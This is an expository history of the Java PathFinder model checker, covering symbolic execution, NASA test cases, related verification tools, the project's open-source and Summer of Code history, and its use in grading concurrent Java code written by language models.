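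When a branch depends on a symbolic value, Symbolic PathFinder creates a choice generator with two alternatives. It adds the branch condition to the path condition for one alternative and the negation for the other. It passes each path condition to a solver, and JPF backtracks if the solver finds that the condition cannot be satisfied. JPF handles the rest of the search, including thread schedules, as usual.

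Since ordinary values still work, a program can start normally and switch to symbolic values partway through. A user might run a server until it reaches a suspicious state, then have a listener replace selected values with symbolic ones. This gives the method under test a realistic starting point and keeps path conditions short.

### Testing a launch-abort program

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried Symbolic PathFinder on the Onboard Abort Executive, prototype software for a NASA spacecraft, the Crew Exploration Vehicle. During launch, the program checks sensor readings against flight rules, and if the readings break a rule, it chooses the safest way to abort. They analysed a Java model of the program, which had about 600 lines and 65 input variables.

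Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center had spent more than 20 hours writing tests by hand, and the tests still missed some combinations of flight rules and aborts. Random testing triggered only a few flight rules and no aborts, because few random inputs satisfy the complicated conditions that trigger them. Symbolic PathFinder generated about 200 tests in less than a minute and covered all the aborts and flight rules. A typical path condition had 70 to 85 parts.

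While generating the tests, it also found a case in which the program chose no abort even though a flight rule was broken, and the developers fixed the error. The tests proved more valuable later, when the engineers ran them on the next version of the software and one exposed a serious design error. Correcting it meant changing several other modules as well.

Some of the first tests were physically impossible, such as one in which the spacecraft was travelling at 24,000 feet per second at an altitude of 0 feet. The researchers therefore added limits on the inputs. Some limits came from experts, and others came from the lowest and highest values in simulated flights, widened slightly to avoid excluding real failures. The researchers also restricted each test to one broken flight rule because the prototype could not handle several at once, so the study's "full coverage" excludes launches that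 break more than one rule.

### Loops, hard constraints and the number of paths

The abort program suited symbolic execution because it was short and consisted mostly of decisions. Loops are harder because if a loop runs `n` times and `n` is a symbol, every possible number of repetitions is a separate path, so the search may never end. JPF normally stops when it reaches a state it has already stored, but no algorithm can always decide whether two symbolic states are equivalent. Symbolic PathFinder therefore limits the depth of the search or the length of the path condition, and can miss errors beyond the limit.

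Solvers are also limited in the constraints they can handle. Some handle only linear constraints, which rules out multiplying two unknowns, for example, while others are better at functions such as sines and square roots. *Symbolic PathFinder* (Păsăreanu and Rungta, 2010) lists three solvers that users could choose from at the time.

Even without loops, the number of paths grows quickly. Twenty independent branches in a row produce more than a million paths (2²⁰), each with its own constraints to solve. Păsăreanu and Rungta say the tool scales poorly for both reasons, and the 2008 paper recommends it mainly for single methods or small subsystems.

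Symbolic PathFinder can still handle larger programs if the aim is to find an error and not to cover everything. It found two deadlocks and a data race in programs of about 7,000 lines that used Java's own `Vector` class, each in under 8 seconds. Păsăreanu and Rungta also report that Fujitsu used it to test web applications of more than 60,000 lines, but they do not say what it found. JPF as a whole was usually limited to about 10,000 lines, but NASA Tech Briefs' *Model Checker for Java Programs* (2007) reports that it had found errors in concurrent programs of up to 100,000 lines.

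### Tools built on JPF or inspired by it

Other researchers extended Symbolic PathFinder. *Badger* (2018) combines it with fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs, to study how much work a program can be made to do. *Shadow Symbolic Execution with Java PathFinder* (2018) presents a tool that generates tests for changes to a program. On 51 small artificial changes, the tool needed far fewer tests than Symbolic PathFinder, but users had to mark each change by hand. The paper warns against generalizing the results to real programs.

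JDart and Java Ranger are also symbolic execution tools built on JPF. Agent JPF instead checks autonomous agents whose programs contain explicit beliefs and goals. It examines what an agent decides given its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true.

Artho and colleagues also name two separate model checkers that JPF inspired, JNuke for Java bytecode and MoonWalker for Microsoft's .NET platform. Neither supports native methods.

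Havelund instead developed Java PathExplorer, which examines a single run of a program and does not search for others. This approach, called runtime verification, grew out of the same interest as the race and deadlock detectors he had added to JPF. Havelund and Visser explain that Havelund wanted a tool that spacecraft designers could use on full-size programs within a couple of years. They thought automatic test generation was at least five years from maturity, and engineers at JPL doubted that it would ever work without a person devising the tests. The abort program's 200 tests were generated about six years later, although people still had to supply the limits on the inputs.

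Java PathExplorer adds code to a program's bytecode to report events to an observer, which can run on another computer. The observer checks them against rules about the order of events. It also looks for potential deadlocks by drawing an arrow from lock A to lock B whenever a thread takes B while holding A. A loop of arrows indicates a potential deadlock, even if none occurred in that run. Loops can be of any length, so this method can detect deadlocks among three or more threads, which GoodLock could not.

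The observer can detect a violation of the rules about order only if the violation occurs during the run. Somebody also has to write the rules, and Havelund and Visser found that engineers had trouble stating what their software should do, even in English.

### JBMC and the verification competition

JPF's best-documented rival for Java is JBMC, which Brenguier, Cordeiro and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Bounded Model Checking Tool for Java Bytecode*. It extends CBMC, a model checker for C, and, like JPF1, translates the program into another form. The user chooses a bound, such as 10 repetitions of each loop, and JBMC combines the program's behaviour up to that bound and the condition that an error occurs into one logical formula. Any values a solver finds that satisfy the formula describe a failing run. If there are none, the program has no such error within the bound.

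JBMC can check many paths at once. It also models numbers bit by bit, so it can detect wraparound errors like the one in `x - y`. But the formula becomes very large if loops need many repetitions. Brenguier and colleagues list strings and floating-point numbers as its strengths, and threads and library support as its weaknesses. Like JPF, JBMC relies on hand-written models of library classes, and many are missing.

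The annual software verification competition SV-COMP compares Java tools on a common set of test programs. JPF and Symbolic PathFinder both entered in 2019, but JBMC won. In 2020 Java Ranger, which is built on JPF, came first and JBMC second. *BlueCov* (Güdemann, 2022) reports that JBMC had won once by then and had otherwise always finished in the top three. The rankings are a poor guide to choosing a tool for programs with many threads, since JBMC's developers say that such programs remain very hard for it to analyse.

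## Open-source release, Summer of Code and present use (2005–2026)

NASA released JPF as open source in April 2005 on SourceForge, a website where programmers share code. The team registered the project on 18 April, according to SourceForge's *JavaPathFinder*, and posted the source code on 26 April. John Penix, a team member, announced NASA's press release that day in the project's *JavaPathFinder / News*, writing, "After many years of leaning on the rock, it actually moved!"

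The next few posts were mostly about problems. Users had to find several other libraries to run JPF until the team uploaded those as well. JPF also did not work with Java 1.5, then the newest version, because a library it used to read bytecode could not handle small changes in the file format. By the end of August, the team had a fix in the development code, and Penix was telling people to use that code instead of the 1.0 release, which had several bugs.

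Artho and colleagues call JPF the first NASA software project released in this way. The project's 2011 Google Summer of Code profile, *The Java Pathfinder Team*, calls it only one of the first NASA projects to go open source while still under development. The weaker claim is safer because neither source names other candidates.

### From SourceForge to GitHub

In 2009 JPF moved to a NASA server, which also hosted its documentation and extensions. People outside NASA could get accounts to edit the documentation, but the project still depended on a government machine. According to Java Pathfinder's news page, the website for the 2013 JPF workshop went offline that October "due to the shutdown", presumably the US federal government's.

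The project moved to GitHub in 2017. Artho and colleagues say this made it easier to accept outside contributions and to run the tests automatically after every change. The old version-control software was too slow to export the project's long history, so in 2018 the team imported the whole code base as a single initial commit. GitHub's record of who wrote what starts with that commit.

SourceForge lists JPF under the NASA Open Source Agreement, but by 2019 the project had switched to the Apache licence, a standard licence familiar to many companies and open-source projects.

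*JavaPathfinder Tutorial* (Mehlitz, 2010) reports that most users were academics and that the team was working with more than 20 universities. Several large companies also used JPF, but apart from Fujitsu they rarely talked about it. Downloads had started at 6,000 a month and settled at about 10 a day. The NASA team was small and relied on outside help.

Mehlitz also gives an example from industry, a large web application that sometimes deadlocked. Engineers first had to write stand-ins for parts of the program that JPF could not run. JPF then searched for almost four hours, used nearly 10 GB of memory, and found a deadlock among 18 threads. Three pairs of threads had missed each other's signals, the same kind of error that stopped Remote Agent in space. Mehlitz estimates that analysing the 70 MB record of the failure by hand would have taken months.

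### Google Summer of Code

Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source projects. Google selects the participating organisations, and each contributor works remotely for about three months with a mentor from one of them, as Java Pathfinder's *JPF Google Summer of Code 2022* (2022) explains. In 2026, 15,245 people applied for 1,141 places at 184 organisations, according to Google's *The Journey Begins* (2026).

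JPF first took part in Google Summer of Code in 2008, then from 2011 to 2013 and in every year from 2016 to 2026, when it again appeared on the programme's list of organisations. Its participation in other years is less clear. JPF's news page has a call for proposals and a selection of summer projects in 2010, but no notice that Google had accepted the team, and it has no entry for 2014 or 2015.

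Google listed 11 Summer of Code projects for JPF in 2011. The program's 2019 page lists six, and its page *The JPF team* lists three for 2024. The later pages include only successful projects, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. Some students worked on research ideas, such as detecting infinite loops or repairing programs automatically. Others did maintenance, such as replacing JPF's build system.

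Most mentors are university researchers who use JPF in their own work. They also presented new extensions and experiments at an annual JPF workshop, usually held alongside a large software engineering conference. The news page lists a workshop for every year from 2011 to 2019. Java Pathfinder's *JPF Workshop 2017 Accepted Papers* includes papers on the tool for testing program changes with shadow symbolic execution, a visual display of JPF's results, and a way to take a failure found by JPF and replay it on an ordinary JVM.

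### A student project: jpf-concurrent

One of the first student projects became a widely used extension. Java 1.5 had introduced a library of tools for concurrent programs, including locks, counters and tables that several threads can use at once. Programs that used the library were hard for JPF to check because JPF explored thread switches inside the library as well as in the program, which made state explosion worse. Some versions of the library also called native code that JPF could not run.

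Ujma and Shafiei (2012), in *jpf-concurrent*, describe a solution that Google funded in 2008 and 2011. The extension substitutes model classes for the library's own classes. In JPF's memory, a shared table then consists of a single integer, its version number. The actual contents are on the host JVM, outside the search:

1. The program adds an entry to the table, which is at version 4.
2. JPF passes the call to the host JVM, which stores the new contents as version 5.
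3. The integer in JPF's memory changes from 4 to 5.
4. If JPF later backtracks, it restores the 4, and the table has its old contents again.

JPF treats the whole call as one step, so no other thread can interrupt it. Ujma and Shafiei measured the effect on three test programs, each built around one class from the library. These are the results for the largest number of threads they could test:

| Class | Threads | States without extension | States with extension | Time without extension | Time with extension |
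|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 6 | 10.0 million | 1.9 million | 75 min | 14 min |
| Table | 12 | 4.6 million | 3.2 million | 58 min | 27 min |
| Counter | 12 | 3.7 million | 3.2 million | 30 min | 26 min |

The lock gained most because the library's version contains many points where threads wait for each other. The counter gained little because its operations were already single steps.

Some methods were difficult to move to the host JVM. For example, a table looking up an entry may have to call the program's own code to test whether two keys are equal, and that code exists only inside JPF. The extension runs such methods in JPF, but still as one step. A drawback not included in the measurements is that JPF no longer checks the library itself, so it will miss any error there. The trade-off is usually worthwhile, since most users want to check their own program.

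### Why Java 11 nearly broke JPF

New versions of Java normally run old programs without changes. Java 11 was the first long-term support version to give up full compatibility, although most programs needed few changes. JPF needed many because it is itself a JVM and depends on internal parts of Java that ordinary programs never use. Getting it to compile took a year, and about 75% of its regression tests, which check that existing features still work, then failed. Artho and colleagues needed another four years to deal with the major changes.

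One of these was the module system, which divides Java's class library into units with explicit dependencies and stores them in a new file format. JPF used to read the library's files directly but now gets them from the host JVM.

A second change affected something much more common, joining pieces of text:

```
System.out.println("Number " + i);
```

The Java 8 compiler turned `"Number " + i` into ordinary method calls that created a text buffer, added the two values to it, and converted the result to a string. JPF could execute these calls. The Java 11 compiler instead produces a single instruction that makes the JVM create a method for joining the values while the program is running. The standard JVM does this with internal functions and native code that JPF does not support, so even a program that printed one line could fail.

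JPF now joins the pieces itself, which is easy for text and numbers. If a piece is an object, JPF first has to convert it to text by calling its `toString()` method, which may belong to the program under test. Preliminary support for this produced the first large drop in failing tests.

Java 11 also replaced or restricted many internal interfaces. For example, JPF had a simplified model class for formatting dates, but the new date code was too complicated to imitate this way. The developers instead added support for the more general mechanisms underneath, so JPF could run more of Java's own code. This took more work at first but left them with fewer model classes to maintain. Overall, they wrote about 10,000 lines of code and more than 140 new tests.

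Artho and colleagues credit Summer of Code as a major factor in this work because students could spend a summer on development that did not directly serve a short-term research goal. The programme supported their paper, but the project lists are consistent with their assessment. Gayan Weerakutti worked on Java 9 support in 2018, according to Google Summer of Code, and Yuvaraj Anbarasan worked on the build system in 2019. Amgad Rady worked on the new joining instruction in 2020. In the proposal *Support Java 11/12 for jpf-core*, Rady warned that people were unlikely to use JPF if it stayed on Java 8. The 2024 paper's acknowledgements include all three.

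### Java 17 and the people who maintain JPF

Students have since worked on making JPF handle Java 17, the next version with long-term support. Khawaja (2025), in *Google Summer of Code 2025 Final Work Product*, reports 14 changes to JPF's core. They added support for records (compact classes for holding data) and sealed classes (which limit what other classes may extend them). Another change made JPF accept Java 17 bytecode files, which it had rejected because of their version number. Khawaja concludes that JPF can now analyse Java 17 applications.

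The JPF team's *Project Ideas* for the 2026 programme gives a more cautious account. It says that JPF fully supports only Java 8 and 11, with some limits even there, and that Java 17 support is in progress on a separate branch. It still lists records and sealed classes as examples of missing features, but much of its text also appears in Java Pathfinder's *GSoC 2025 Project Ideas*, which predates Khawaja's project, so the examples may be out of date. Java 17 support probably works in part but is not yet in the main version. Some extensions are further behind and were still moving to Java 11 in 2025.

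The people who work on JPF have also changed. NASA Ames led the 2011 Summer of Code team, with mentors from seven universities in the United States, South Africa, Japan and the Czech Republic. The 2024 paper has five authors, none of whom gives a NASA address. Cyrille Artho is at KTH in Stockholm, Pavel Pařízek is at Charles University in Prague, one author is at Nanjing and another is at Stanford. The fifth gives only a city in India.

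NASA's software catalogue still lists the project, under the title *Java Pathfinder (JPF) core system*, and the team's 2024 profile includes researchers from Ames. The profile is weak evidence of who is active now, because the 2026 version still describes the 2024 team. The future of the core seems to depend heavily on Artho, who mentored work on it in 2018, 2019, 2020, 2024 and 2025 and is the only possible mentor named for either of the core projects proposed for 2026.

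### A test on 39 small programs

In *Petrify*, Shenoy and Furia (2026) ran JPF and their own tool, jPetrify, on 39 programs that averaged 70 lines, 36 of which contained a deadlock. jPetrify translates a program's bytecode into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to represent what each thread is doing and which locks it holds. It then searches the net for deadlocks. Each tool had 15 minutes per program.

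JPF gave no wrong verdicts. It neither missed a deadlock nor reported a false one on any program it finished. But it did not finish 13 of the 39:

| Result for JPF | Programs |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 26 |
| Newer Java features not supported | 5 |
| Out of memory | 7 |
| Out of time | 1 |

jPetrify got 38 right and ran out of memory on the other. Shenoy and Furia say that this is not a direct comparison, and the choice of programs bears them out. They included recent Java features deliberately to show what jPetrify could handle, and left out programs that relied on features it could not, especially arrays. They also wrote some programs specifically to be hard to search. One that exhausted JPF's memory was a version of the dining philosophers with eight threads, the same number that had defeated JPF's plain searches in Groce and Visser's experiments. A different search order might have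 found the deadlock, as it did then.

JPF has checked bytecode since 2000. Shenoy and Furia describe it in passing as a tool that works on source code, which was true of JPF1, the subject of the paper they cite. They were somewhat surprised that JPF could analyse the three test programs written in Kotlin, but it could do so because Kotlin also compiles to bytecode.

The trouble with Java 11 showed that changes in Java can affect even a tool that works on bytecode. jPetrify handles such changes more easily, partly because it never runs the program. It can replace an unsupported instruction with one that does nothing, at the risk of a wrong answer. JPF has to execute the instruction to determine what happens next.

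### Judging code written by language models

JPF has also been used to evaluate AI systems that write code. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, used it to judge concurrent Java programs written by 23 language models. Most tests of AI-written code run each program on a few inputs, which is a poor way to find errors that depend on thread schedules. Corina Păsăreanu, one of the developers of Symbolic PathFinder, co-wrote the paper.

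The benchmark has 115 problems. Huang and colleagues took 43 from a textbook on Java concurrency and used a language model to write variants of some of them. They kept 72 variants after checking them by hand. The models had to write their solutions in Java 8, partly because JPF supports it well. A solution passed if it compiled and JPF reported no errors. JPF listeners checked for deadlocks and data races, and also counted threads, since some models wrote thread-safe programs that started only one thread.

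Each problem specified a small number of threads and repetitions to keep the searches manageable. Huang and colleagues also wrote a reference solution for each problem and measured how deep JPF had to search to cover it. For the models' programs, they set the depth limit at ten times that depth. They also set a time limit, which was nine seconds in the configuration they show. A pass therefore means that JPF found no error within these limits.

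GPT-5 did best, solving 89 problems (77%) on the first try and 105 (91%) within three tries. Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 78 on the first try, and Gemini 3 Pro third with 76. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

The scores also depend on JPF. If JPF crashed or ran out of resources, Huang and colleagues counted the program as wrong, reasoning that JPF had no such trouble with the reference solutions. They acknowledge that some of these programs may have been correct. Such cases account for 15 of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failures but only 4 of GPT-5's. If all of those programs were correct, the two models would tie at 93.

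To check how reliable a pass was, Huang and colleagues read 115 of the 829 programs that had passed on the first try and confirmed that 106 (92%) were correct. The other nine had errors that JPF was not checking for. In one, two threads were supposed to share an object, but each created its own, so they never interacted and nothing could go wrong between them. JPF could have caught some of these errors if the programs had contained assertions about what they should do.

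The 92% figure is precision, the share of passing programs that were correct, although the paper at one point calls it recall, the share of correct programs that passed. Measuring recall would have required checking the rejected programs for correct solutions too. Huang and colleagues read the 23 programs rejected for running only one thread and found that 19 were designed for several threads but never started them. They report no such check of the programs that failed for other reasons, so the number of correct solutions the benchmark rejected is unknown.
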